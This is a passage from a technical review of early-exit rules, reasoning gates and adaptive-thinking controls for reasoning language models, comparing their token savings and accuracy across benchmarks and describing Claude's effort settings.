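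The single-signal rules saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 settings. The exceptions, both in the table, were Qwen3-32B on GSM8K and on GPQA-Diamond. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later have corrected, so a rule based on confidence can meet a 5% limit only with a very strict threshold, which few traces pass early. The test is slightly unfair to these rules because the four share one error allowance, so each has to pass a stricter check. But even with the whole allowance, the rule based on identical answers saved less than the static budget in 14 settings.

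DEER, which also relies on confidence, did much better in Mo and colleagues' test, probably because it measures confidence at words such as "Wait" rather than at fixed token counts.

The static budget does well partly because it leaves short traces alone. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* instead tested ending every trace at a set fraction of its full length, from 50% to 95%. This lost more accuracy than an activation probe on every benchmark outside the probe's training data, and the gap was largest on AIME 2025. Cutting by proportion shortens quick solutions as well as slow ones. It is also impossible in a live service, since nobody knows the full length in advance.

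In principle, a rule that adapts to each trace should never do worse than a token budget. Guan and colleagues used the correct answers to find the best stopping points, and the ideal early exit was always at least as accurate as the ideal budget for the same number of tokens, even when each question could have its own budget. This is largely because early exit can stop each trace at a different point. The result still implies that adaptive rules do worse than budgets on MMLU-Pro because their signals are too weak, so a better signal could change the ranking.

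### Safe to stop with a wrong answer

LearnStop's classifier learns whether stopping is safe, not whether the trial answer is correct. The two labels differ in only one of the four possible cases:

| Trial answer | Full reasoning | Is the trial answer correct? | Is it safe to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| Correct | Wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Correct | No | No |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | Yes |

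Stopping early loses no accuracy when the model would still get the question wrong after more reasoning. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models (2026)*, an early-exit rule stopped reasoning on 369 of 768 questions and returned wrong answers to 25 of them. Continued reasoning would have corrected only two of those 25. A classifier trained to predict whether the current answer is correct would be taught to keep reasoning on all 25, while one trained to predict whether stopping is safe would be taught to do so only on the two that could be corrected.

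The label used to train the classifier matters most when the model often fails. With full reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 40% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong. LearnStop saved 23.9% of the model's tokens on this benchmark, while the same classifier trained on correctness saved 7.6%. Most of the difference came from questions the model failed, which contributed 16.2 percentage points to LearnStop's saving and 4.8 to the other classifier's. With Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, the choice of label changed the saving from 3.6% to 19.2%. With Qwen3-8B on the same questions, it made little difference, and the correctness label did slightly better.

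### Hard questions that settle late

The tasks differ in when the model reaches an answer that lasts. For questions that full reasoning gets right, Dong and colleagues count an answer as settled from the first checkpoint after which every trial answer is correct. These are the figures for Qwen3-32B:

| Task | Mean trace (tokens) | Half of correct answers settled by | Slowest tenth settled after | Wrong with full reasoning |
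|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 932 | 256 | 512 | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 3,575 | 512 | 3,072 | 6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,106 | 0 | 2,048 | 18% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,943 | 1,024 | 5,835 | 37% |

The slowest tenth of correct answers largely determines how short a static budget can be. On GPQA-Diamond, full reasoning answers 63% of the questions correctly, and a tenth of those answers settle only after 5,835 tokens. A budget of that length could lose the correct answer to up to 6.3% of all questions, which is over the limit. A safe budget has to be longer than the average trace, so it shortens only the longest traces and saves just 4.7%. With Qwen3-8B, the slowest tenth settled after 7,524 tokens and the static budget saved 4.0%.

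LearnStop can stop quick questions early while letting slow ones continue. This could save a lot on GPQA-Diamond, where half of the correct answers have settled by token 1,024. However, LearnStop's 14.6-point lead over the static budget on this task probably overstates its advantage. The calibration set had only 99 questions, and the static budget that passed was more cautious than necessary, losing 1.0% of questions on average compared with LearnStop's 1.8%. When Dong and colleagues compared the two at the same measured loss, the lead shrank to 3.7 points.

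On GSM8K, by contrast, even the slowest tenth of questions settle on an answer after about half the length of an average trace. A static budget can therefore shorten many traces without affecting questions whose answers haven't settled. LearnStop saves more by stopping some traces at 128 or 256 tokens, but the static budget achieves two thirds of LearnStop's saving.

### Savings on questions the model gets wrong

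On MMLU-Pro, a static budget saved a third of the tokens, even though the model takes about the length of an average trace to settle on its answers to the slowest tenth of questions. Much of that saving came from questions the model was going to get wrong, so late answers do not explain the result. The next table shows how many percentage points of each saving came from those questions, again for Qwen3-32B.

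| Task | Static budget, total saving | On failed questions | LearnStop, total saving | On failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6 | 7.1 | 50.6 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 18.3 | 6.4 | 28.7 | 4.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 8.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.7 | 3.0 | 19.2 | 10.8 |

More than half of both savings on GPQA-Diamond came from failed questions, compared with 12% of LearnStop's saving on GSM8K. A high saving on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a rule can recognise easy questions. Failed questions also have long traces. On GSM8K, about 3% of questions accounted for 7.1 points of the static budget's saving, so the budget cut these traces by, on average, more than twice the length of an average trace.

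Dong and colleagues attribute the static budget's advantage on MMLU-Pro to these failures. Their figures support this for three of the four models. For Qwen3-32B, where the gap was largest, failed questions account for only 5.6 of the 14.3 points, and the rest comes from questions the model gets right. LearnStop's features seem to be part of the problem. A version with only the two length features saved 29.1%, compared with 19.2% for the full version. With 500 training questions, the classifier may have learned patterns in confidence and stability that did not hold for new questions.

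Rules that wait for certainty can waste tokens on questions the model is unlikely to answer correctly. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting (2025)*, the paper that introduced EAT, describes GPQA-Diamond questions on which the entropy never stabilised and the rule let the model use its entire token allowance. A plain token limit would have been better for these questions. The paper's main GPQA-Diamond results exclude them because they cover only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time by the end of its reasoning. In real use, a model following the rule would also spend tokens on the excluded questions.

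*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning (2026)* divided the AIME 2025 problems into easy and difficult ones for each model, based on the model's accuracy with full reasoning. CUSUM, an exit rule based on entropy, saved many tokens on the easy problems with very little loss of accuracy for every model. On the difficult problems, it saved 20.2% of tokens with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at similar accuracy, but less with the stronger Qwen3 models. The paper suggests that Qwen3's reasoning on difficult problems contains less waste. The weaker model may also have been failing most of those problems, so stopping its reasoning early could hardly lower its score. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each group is small.

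### An audit of ten methods

The tests so far use questions with short answers that a program can mark. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a wider audit of ten stopping methods, five models and eight benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general knowledge. LiveCodeBench covers programming, and TruthfulQA and HaluEval test whether a model repeats falsehoods or invents facts. The model wrote one full trace for each question. Nguyen and colleagues then ran every method on that trace, showing it only the text up to each checkpoint, and had the model write a new answer wherever a method stopped.

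They compare each method with an oracle that knows the correct answers. From a fixed list of token budgets, it chooses the shortest one that produces a correct answer. Their measure, TITE, multiplies two numbers:

TITE = G × E, where G ≈ (a − a₀) / (a_H − a₀) and E = min(1, C_H / C)

Here, a is the method's accuracy, a₀ the accuracy with no reasoning, and a_H the oracle's accuracy. C and C_H are the numbers of tokens the method and the oracle use, including those for trial answers. G is 0 for any method that is no more accurate than answering directly.

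On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b scored 38.5% with no reasoning, 62.4% with the oracle and 52.8% with DEER. DEER's G is therefore 14.3/23.9, or 0.60. Its TITE was only 0.074, so it used about eight times as many tokens as the oracle. DEER lost no accuracy compared with full reasoning, which scored 51.0%. TITE is very demanding, and a low score can mean wasted tokens, lost answers or both.

Luck also raises the oracle's accuracy. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question from HaluEval, at least one of two tries will be correct 75% of the time, and the oracle will select it. No practical rule could match that, so the gap to the oracle overstates how much a stopping rule could improve, especially on questions with few options.

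Accuracy is easier to interpret. The table averages it over the five models, giving each equal weight.

| Method | Mathematics and science | Code | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 39.1% | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.7% | 45.2% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 84.2% | 54.5% | 69.4% |
| Statistical Early Exit | 76.1% | 45.4% | 58.3% |
| PUMA | 70.4% | not tested | 56.7% |
| EntroCut | 69.9% | 37.0% | 55.2% |
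| DEER | 69.7% | 42.4% | 55.3% |
| Thought Calibration | 50.7% | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| TERMINATOR | 44.9% | 35.5% | 46.1% |

Statistical Early Exit, which uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to stop, kept its accuracy because it used almost as much computation as full reasoning. Among the methods that saved a useful amount of computation, PUMA, DEER and EntroCut (a rule based on entropy) lost 5 to 6 points of accuracy on mathematics and science. The best TITE for each model ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 on those tasks, but was below 0.15 on code for every model except Gemma 4 E4B.

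Reasoning adds only 5 points over a direct answer in the factuality tests, so G can be low even when a method loses very little accuracy. With DEER, Gemma 4 E4B matched full reasoning at 55.9%, and R1-Qwen3-8B gained 2.5 points. But Qwen3.5-4B fell from 56.9% to 46.5%, below the 52.4% it scored with no reasoning.

#### Why code is awkward

Most rules in the audit depend on short trial answers, but in code each trial answer takes about 600 tokens. Ten of them would add up to more than half the length of the average LiveCodeBench trace that Guan and colleagues measured. Shorter samples mostly contain boilerplate, which the model writes with high confidence whether or not it has solved the problem.

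Agreement is also harder to check, because two programs can look different and do the same thing, or differ by one character and give different results. Nguyen and colleagues therefore left PUMA, Dynasor and Liu and Wang's rule out of the comparison on code. For the other methods that use trial answers, they allowed samples five times as long and lowered the thresholds slightly. DEER still lost 8.5 points with Qwen3.5-9B and 5.4 with Qwen3.5-4B.

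#### Methods that do not transfer

Nguyen and colleagues trained TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration on mathematics problems and used the other methods with their default settings. With R1-Qwen3-8B, TERMINATOR scored 33.5% on factuality, compared with 54.0% for full reasoning. It lost even more on mathematics and science, scoring 28.6% compared with 74.9%, so the change of subject cannot be the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Nagle and colleagues developed TERMINATOR, and their version lost only about a point on MATH-500 with Qwen3-14B. It also scored 95% on HumanEval's programming problems after training only on mathematics. The probes that Nguyen and colleagues retrained for their audit probably worked less well than the originals.

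Default settings did not transfer between models either. On mathematics and science, CoDE-Stop lost 2 points with Gemma 4 E4B and 27 with Qwen3.5-4B. Part of the larger loss may come from Qwen3.5-4B continuing to reason after the forced stop. Up to half of its early exits led to an answer with signs of further reasoning, and the audit's 2,048-token limit on answers may have been too short for these. Continued reasoning cannot explain all such losses, because gpt-oss-20b did almost no reasoning after the stop and still lost 22 points with CoDE-Stop.

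#### Correct answers that do not last

The audit also measured how often a correct early answer is wrong later. Whenever one method stopped with a correct answer, Nguyen and colleagues looked at the methods that stopped later on the same trace and calculated the share of their answers that were wrong. The averages over the five models are:

| Benchmark | Later answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.4% |
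| AIME 2026 | 4.0% |
| GSM8K | 4.6% |
| HaluEval | 8.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 13.1% |

Difficulty does not explain this order. AIME problems are much harder than GSM8K problems, but correct answers were about equally stable on both. A model rarely guesses the right number on an AIME problem, so a correct trial answer usually means it has found the solution. On a multiple-choice question, a correct trial answer can be a guess that the model later abandons. Coding tasks have no options to guess from, but the model writes a new program at each exit, and a later version may contain a new mistake.

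These figures depend on where the ten methods happened to stop. As a check, Nguyen and colleagues chose exit points at random and generated eight answers at each. They averaged the drop in accuracy from the earlier to the later exit over all pairs, counting any improvement as zero. If accuracy at three successive exits is 25%, 75% and 50%, the only drop is from 75% to 50%, and the average over the three pairs is 25/3, or 8.3 points. Random variation produces some drops even if true accuracy never falls, so they subtracted the amount expected in that case.

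The remainder averaged 1.2 points and reached 3.6 for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. Accuracy can therefore really fall as reasoning continues, but the average effect is too small to explain most failures of the stopping rules. Most methods failed most often by stopping before the model had found a reliable answer.

#### Correct answers with weak support

An early answer can be correct even though the trace does not justify it. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, rate how well each trace supported its answer on a scale from 10 to 100. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3.5-9B's correct answers averaged 93.7 with full reasoning and 66.7 with DEER. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model's average fell by only 4.5 points. TERMINATOR with gpt-oss-20b had one of the largest drops on TruthfulQA, from 88.8 to 28.7.

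Some decline is unavoidable, because a shorter trace has less room for an argument. The scores also depend on one judge, and a trace may not show everything the model used to reach its answer. In these cases, the decline doesn't affect users who want only the answer, but it makes the trace much less useful for checking that answer, since a lucky guess and a well-founded answer can look the same without the derivation.

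### Easy, mixed and hard workloads

There is good evidence that early exit saves tokens on easy questions. On GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, Dong and colleagues let the certification procedure choose among static budgets and versions of LearnStop with different numbers of checkpoints. The chosen method saved 49.3% of tokens, or about 460 per request, while accuracy fell by 2.5 points. A static budget alone would have saved about 315 tokens per request. On this task, LearnStop needed only fifty labelled training questions to gain most of its lead over the static budget.

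Accuracy falls quickly as savings grow, even on easy questions. With a 15% limit on lost answers, LearnStop saved 68.9% on GSM8K, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 85.1%. Savings are also small when a model's traces are already short. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 153 reasoning tokens on GSM8K, and neither method saved more than 1.3%.

MMLU-Pro is the closest of these benchmarks to a mixed workload, since it includes both questions the model can answer immediately and questions it never solves. On this benchmark, a static budget saved 24% to 33% without any training and lowered accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. If many of the questions are unsolvable, a rule for giving up, such as the lower threshold Wang and colleagues use, can save more.

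Dong and colleagues' measurements imply another risk for mixed workloads, though nobody has tested it directly. With Qwen3-32B, a static budget certified on GSM8K lost 3.4% of the questions there and 27.0% on GPQA-Diamond. If 95% of a service's questions resembled GSM8K and 5% resembled GPQA-Diamond, that budget would lose about 4.6% overall. The service would meet its 5% limit while losing more than two fifths of the hard questions that full reasoning gets right. LearnStop's losses were almost the same, so switching to that learned rule would not help. An operator who cares about the hard questions would need a separate limit for them.

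On hard questions, measured savings under a 5% limit were small, from 4% to 19% on GPQA-Diamond. They rose sharply under looser limits. At 15%, LearnStop saved 44.6% with Qwen3-32B, and accuracy fell from 63.0% to 56.3%. At 20%, the static budget saved more than LearnStop, 55.0% compared with 51.4%. The best rule for a single hard task may therefore depend on how many losses the operator accepts.

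Savings on AIME problems and programming are less certain because Dong and colleagues tested neither. Results from other tests suggest that savings would be modest if the model solves most problems late in its reasoning, and larger if it fails many of them. Savings from failed problems should shrink as models improve, since stronger models fail fewer problems.

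## Deciding before any reasoning whether to think

A gate, unlike an exit rule, decides before the trace begins whether the model will produce a complete trace or none. It bases this choice on the question, and sometimes on the model's direct answer or its activations after reading the question. When the direct answer is correct, skipping saves the whole trace. But a gate can't use evidence that appears during reasoning, such as trial answers that stop changing or steps that repeat. It also can't reverse a decision to skip reasoning that the question needed.

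### What a perfect gate could achieve

Suppose a model gets a question wrong without reasoning, then reasons about it twice, writing 1,000 tokens each time. Its trial answers become correct and stay correct after 200 tokens in one trace and after 900 in the other. Even if we knew this in advance, a gate would have to let both traces run the full 1,000 tokens to get both answers right. A single token limit for the question would have to be 900. Stopping the traces separately, at 200 and 900 tokens, would average 550.

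The order is the same for any set of recorded traces. A gate can either stop all of a question's traces at zero or let all of them finish. A token limit can do both, since a limit of zero stops every trace at once and a very high limit stops none. Separate exits can reproduce the stopping points of any limit. Token limits therefore include every choice open to a gate, and separate exits include every choice open to token limits. Extra choices can't make the best available one worse, so for any average token budget:

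best accuracy with a gate ≤ best accuracy with a limit per question ≤ best accuracy with an exit per trace

Guan and colleagues make this argument. They measured the differences on the traces from their overthinking study, using the correct answers to find the best choices at each budget. Full reasoning scored 72.3%. Budgets in the table are shares of the tokens that full reasoning used.

| Decision made with hindsight | Budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy | Budget needed for highest accuracy |
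|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Token limit per question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Exit per trace | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

Even a perfect gate would have needed 71% of the tokens to match the accuracy of full reasoning, and it could hardly have exceeded that accuracy. This is partly because AIME and LiveCodeBench make up half the weight in the averages, and the models rarely solved those problems without a reasoning trace, so the gate could seldom skip reasoning safely. It would save more tokens on easier questions.

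### Why hindsight does not pick a winner

The inequality compares the best choices of each kind. A method with more choices also has more bad ones, and a rule without access to the correct answers may pick them. A gate makes one decision per question, while an exit rule with 30 checkpoints has 30 chances to stop on a wrong answer. LearnStop, for example, saved less on MMLU-Pro than a static budget did.

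Chance also makes separate exits look better than a gate in these measurements. An average trace had about 32 cuts, and Guan and colleagues took the highest accuracy measured at any of them, with only 16 answers per cut. For a gate, they compared two accuracies per question, each averaged over 256 answers, so luck had much less effect. The 81% ceiling is the accuracy of full reasoning plus the average accuracy degradation of 9 points. If about 7 of those points are real, as a rough extrapolation from their data suggests, the ceiling is closer to 79%.

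To compare practical methods with these ideals, Guan and colleagues built OTBench, a benchmark that applies a method's decisions to the recorded traces. They adapted one published method of each kind:

- ThinkSwitcher, a gate, predicts the model's accuracy with and without reasoning from features of the question. It skips reasoning if the predicted gain is too small.
- Predictive Scheduling predicts a token limit for each question.
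- ThinkBrake ends a trace when the end-of-thinking marker is almost as probable as the most likely other token.

All three fell short of the ideal for their kind. Guan and colleagues call the gap substantial but don't say how large it is. Their adaptation may explain part of the gap, at least for Predictive Scheduling, which they trained to predict the average length at which a question's traces reach their best point. In the example above, that average is 550 tokens, and a limit of 550 would lose one of the two correct answers.

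### Using confidence in a direct answer

Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, test gates on what they call typed decisions, where the model chooses from a fixed list of options, such as which department should receive a support ticket. They first give the model an empty trace and read the probability of each option letter, so the model writes no text. If the most likely option has a high enough probability, they take it as the answer. Otherwise, the model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens and they read the probabilities again.

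With Qwen3.5-27B, reordering the options changed which one was most likely in 37.5% of decisions, so the gate averages each option's probability over several orders.

The test set had 8,359 decisions, from routine classification to graduate-level science, date arithmetic and chess. Qwen3.5-27B got 62.2% right without thinking and 82.7% with it. From the published counts, the decisions divide as follows:

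| | Right after thinking | Wrong after thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right without thinking | 59.1% | 3.1% |
| Wrong without thinking | 23.6% | 14.2% |

Thinking corrected 1,971 wrong answers and made 260 correct answers wrong. An ideal gate would therefore have the model think on only 23.6% of the decisions and would score 85.8%, three points more than always thinking. Some of that advantage would be luck, because a direct answer can be a correct guess.

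#### Direct answers with an error limit

Ding and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to find what share of decisions each model could answer directly if at most 5% of those answers could be wrong. The share was 24.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. It was 6.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and zero for Qwen3.5-9B.

The result for the 9B model is surprising because its direct answers were more accurate overall than the 4B model's. But Learn-then-Test stops at the first failure, so a few mistakes among the most confident answers are enough to rule out every threshold, even if the model is usually right.

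This limit is much stricter than a 5% limit on lost-correct risk, because it counts errors as a share of the direct answers, not of all questions. The 27B model's wrong direct answers made up less than 1% of all decisions, and thinking would not have corrected all of them. An operator who could accept losing the correct answer on 5% of all decisions could skip reasoning much more often.

#### Low confidence and the benefit of thinking

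In a second test, Ding and colleagues dropped the error limit and chose the threshold on separate questions so that accuracy would stay within one point of always thinking. They also tried an early exit, which checked the answer's probability at up to five points in the trace and stopped once it passed the threshold.

| Method | Accuracy | Decisions with thinking | Thinking tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
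| Never think | 62.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate | 81.6% | 62.4% | 81% |
| Gate with early exit | 81.6% | 64.5% | 72% |
| Always think | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

The early exit used fewer tokens at the same accuracy, though this count leaves out the extra checks. With Qwen3.8-27B, whose traces were less than half as long, the early exit saved almost no tokens beyond those the gate already saved.

Before the runs, Ding and colleagues set a target for the gate. It should keep accuracy within 1.5 points of always thinking while using thinking on at most half of the decisions. All four models met the accuracy condition, but they had to think on 61% to 75% of the decisions.

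The gate missed the target because low confidence indicates that the direct answer may be wrong, not that thinking would help. It sent 97.8% of the chess puzzles on to thinking, but accuracy rose only from 40.4% to 45.8%. It also sent on 99.7% of the date comparisons, and there accuracy rose from 35.5% to 99.0%. The model was unsure in both cases, so a confidence threshold could not separate them.

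Asking the model whether it could make the decision at a glance worked somewhat better than using its confidence. With Qwen3.5-27B, the question scored 0.49 and confidence scored 0.44, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the ideal gate. The question was worse at predicting whether the direct answer was right, but better at finding the decisions that thinking would correct. LearnStop's training relies on a similar distinction. Ding and colleagues suggest training a gate to predict the gain from thinking, which nobody had done for these decisions.

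A simple confidence gate can still be useful when most decisions are easy. On JevBench, a public set of 231 mostly business decisions, Qwen3.5-27B got 224 right when it thought before answering on only 29.4% of them, compared with 226 when it always thought. Skipping the reasoning also saves time. Qwen3.5-4B took about a third of a second to make a direct decision, including the reordering, and a median of 30 seconds when it thought first.

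### Training the model to choose

A developer can also train the reasoning model itself to decide whether to think. The model skips reasoning by writing the end-of-thinking marker as soon as the trace opens. AdaptThink (2025), an early example, trains the model to favour direct answers as long as accuracy does not fall below that of the original model. A reasoning model almost never skips its trace at first, so it would have few direct answers to learn from. AdaptThink therefore forces half of the training attempts to be direct.

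Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, keep this forced split but change the reward. They first have the original model attempt each training problem several times, and record its success rate and average response length. The reward for a new attempt is:

r = V × (1 + λδ) − α

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, α is about 0.9 times the original success rate, and δ sets the size of a bonus for short answers. For a direct answer, λ is 1. For an answer with reasoning, λ = exp(−αT/τ), where T is the length of the response and τ is the original average. The bonus shrinks with length, and it shrinks faster on problems that the original model usually solved:

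| Original success rate | λ, direct answer | λ, half the average length | λ, average length | λ, twice the average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The model gains a lot by skipping the trace on an easy problem but little on a hard one, where it loses the entire reward if the direct answer is wrong.

Shim and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way on about 40,000 competition math problems. They compared it with AdaptThink and with DeepScaleR, a model trained on the same problems without a gate. Accuracy in the next table is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in three attempts, which is higher than accuracy on a single attempt. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems.

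| Model | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus tokens | GSM-Plus direct answers | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | AIME 2024 direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.4% | 590 | – | 46.0% | 14,195 | – |
| AdaptThink | 83.6% | 716 | 87.5% | 44.7% | 5,806 | 48.0% |
| When2Think | 85.7% | 1,052 | 40.3% | 56.0% | 10,236 | 0% |
| When2Think, trained only to think | 86.8% | 1,652 | – | 57.3% | 10,046 | – |
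| DeepScaleR | 85.4% | 1,358 | – | 58.0% | 8,473 | – |

When2Think scored 10 points higher than the original model on AIME 2024 while using 28% fewer tokens. The gate cannot have caused this, because the model never skipped reasoning on those problems. DeepScaleR did about as well with fewer tokens, so the gain probably comes from further training on mathematics.

The gate's effect is clearer on GSM-Plus, where When2Think used 36% fewer tokens than the version trained only to think and scored 1.1 points lower. It still used far more tokens than the original model, whose answers were already short. On MATH-500, When2Think reasoned in about 20% of its responses at the easiest of five difficulty levels and in over 70% at the hardest. At the easiest level, average response length fell from 1,199 tokens to 619, with 95.8% accuracy.

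Shim and colleagues criticise AdaptThink for giving hard problems too little reasoning, but their AIME result is weak evidence for this. AdaptThink lost 1.3 points, which is less than half a problem out of 30 and well within the variation between runs, and it used 59% fewer tokens. The test by Dong and colleagues is a better reason for caution, since AdaptThink-7B lost many more correct answers on MMLU-Pro than you would expect from its average accuracy.

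### When thinking lowers accuracy

A gate can improve accuracy if thinking turns some right answers into wrong ones. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, found many such cases with models that read images. On MathVision, a set of 3,040 mathematics problems with diagrams, Qwen3.5-2B scored 40.1% with thinking and 44.2% without. Only 64.5% of its thinking traces finished, and 62.2% of those gave the right answer. The unfinished traces looped or ran out of tokens and were counted as wrong. Raising the limit to 80,000 tokens let most of them finish, but fewer than a quarter were correct.

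Their method, YOTO, starts with direct answers and lets the model think at most once:

1. The model gives up to four direct answers. An activation probe estimates the probability that each is correct, and YOTO adds up these probabilities for identical answers. If one answer reaches a total of 2, YOTO returns it.
2. Otherwise, the model starts to reason. Another probe repeatedly estimates the chance that the trace will finish with a correct answer, and YOTO abandons the trace if this falls below 11.8%.
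3. If the trace finishes, its answer adds 1 to the total for that answer, and the highest total wins. If not, the model gives up to four more direct answers.

If three matching answers have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the probabilities add up to 2.1, so the model would not think at all. Two matching answers are never enough, because their probabilities always add up to less than 2.

Unlike the other exit rules, YOTO discards a failed trace instead of taking a trial answer from it. It raised Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy to 57.3%, but used 54,000 tokens per problem, compared with 22,600 for thinking. With settings that kept it within thinking's token budget, it still reached 53.0%. Most of the gain comes from combining several direct answers, since YOTO without any thinking scored 55.4%. Thinking mattered more for InternVL3.5-2B, which scored 31.1% with YOTO's direct answers and 41.2% with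 the full method.

Thinking can also lower accuracy in tasks without images. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked models whether strings of letters were palindromes. After four worked examples, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%, or about 53 more mistakes on 800 strings. The model always returned a valid answer, so unfinished traces were not the cause. However, Larni and colleagues had it always choose the most likely next token, which can make reasoning models perform worse.

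The effect varied by model and task. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without thinking on the easier tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B appeared to benefit from thinking on several tasks, but it still reasoned in its "non-thinking" setting, which only stopped the researchers' software from counting the reasoning.

### Whether "no thinking" means no reasoning

Even when a setting removes the trace, a model may still reason in its visible reply. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often this happens. They switched thinking off in six models, or to its minimum in the case of Gemini 3 Flash, and had GPT-5.5 check whether the text before each answer contained a step of reasoning. Five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's labels 98.8% of the time on average. Lei and colleagues then repeated the test with an explicit instruction to answer without any reasoning.

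| Type of question | Replies with reasoning, thinking off | Replies with reasoning, thinking off and told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

Even one short equation counts as reasoning here, so these figures show how often models reason in their replies, not how much.

The type of answer requested can affect how often a model reasons, even when the underlying question stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B. With thinking off, the model reasoned in 87% of its replies to the original questions. This fell to 37% when the question proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, and rose to 90% when there were no options.

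Suppressing visible reasoning barely reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by about 15 points on open-ended mathematics across the five models whose thinking can be switched off completely. Starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box suppressed reasoning more strongly, and cut accuracy from 83.8% to 32.8% on four models. Much of what looks like direct answering in mathematics therefore depends on reasoning in the reply.

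#### Training that brings the reasoning back

Developers sometimes train a model with thinking off to improve its quick answers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct answers in this mode. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model with thinking on. But its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words and phrases that signal rechecking, such as "wait", became ten times as common.

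The trained model seems to have recovered part of a skill it already had. When Zhu and colleagues exaggerated the change training had made to its weights, accuracy rose as high as 72% but never passed 74%. The model also began to write end-of-thinking markers in up to 51% of replies, although its empty trace was already closed.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of such a gain depends on the return of thinking. They measured the average difference between a model's activations with thinking on and off. In each trained model, they removed the shift towards thinking that training had caused. Across nine trained versions of three models, 42% to 79% of the accuracy gain depended on this shift. Adding the measured difference to the untrained models reproduced 92% to 110% of the best trained version's gain.

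Removing the shift also made the models repeat themselves more, so some of the lost accuracy could be damage from the intervention. But changing the activations in a random direction had almost no effect. In two versions where training had moved the model away from thinking and lowered its accuracy, undoing the shift raised accuracy.

#### Comparing the two modes fairly

These findings make it risky to compare modes by name. If "no thinking" replies contain reasoning, the accuracy gap between the modes understates the value of reasoning, and counting only trace tokens overstates how many tokens a gate saves. In tests by Shim and colleagues, AdaptThink's direct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 3,227 tokens, too long to be immediate answers. Guan and colleagues' budgets count only trace tokens, so they leave out any reasoning in the reply. ThinkJev avoids this problem because the model writes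 nothing before Ding and colleagues read its direct answer, but the method works only with a list of options.

Training methods are also hard to compare by their accuracy with thinking off. Liu and Honavar found that, at the same accuracy, training Qwen models on example solutions moved them more than twice as far towards thinking as reinforcement learning did. A method can therefore appear to improve quick answers when it mostly makes the model reason for longer. A fairer baseline would be the original model with thinking on and the same number of tokens. For the Qwen3-8B that Zhu and colleagues trained, the original model's replies averaged 16,000 to 18,000 tokens with thinking on. The fairer test would cut those replies to about 7,200 tokens and compare their accuracy with the trained model's 43%.

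## Adaptive thinking in deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used open-weight models. Customers of a commercial model have much less control over the trace. They usually choose a general level of effort, and the model determines how much to think about each request. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking.

### Who decides how much a model thinks

Claude, Anthropic's model family, can think at length about one request in a conversation and skip thinking on the next. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question might get a direct answer, while a tricky debugging task leads to more reasoning. Customers can influence this through an effort setting with five levels. At low effort, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks. At medium it might skip simple queries, and at high it thinks about most requests that would benefit. At the top two levels, xhigh and max,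 it thinks more often and more deeply. Most models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium.

Effort is only "soft guidance", and no level guarantees that Claude will think. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking* stated that Claude always thinks at the top two levels. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and a table in its *Adaptive thinking* states that Claude always thinks at those two levels and at high effort. The table probably follows older wording from Anthropic.

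Customers can cap the total output of current Claude models, which includes both reasoning and reply, but they cannot set a separate token budget for thinking. Some models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, let customers turn thinking off, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 return an error if a customer tries to do so.

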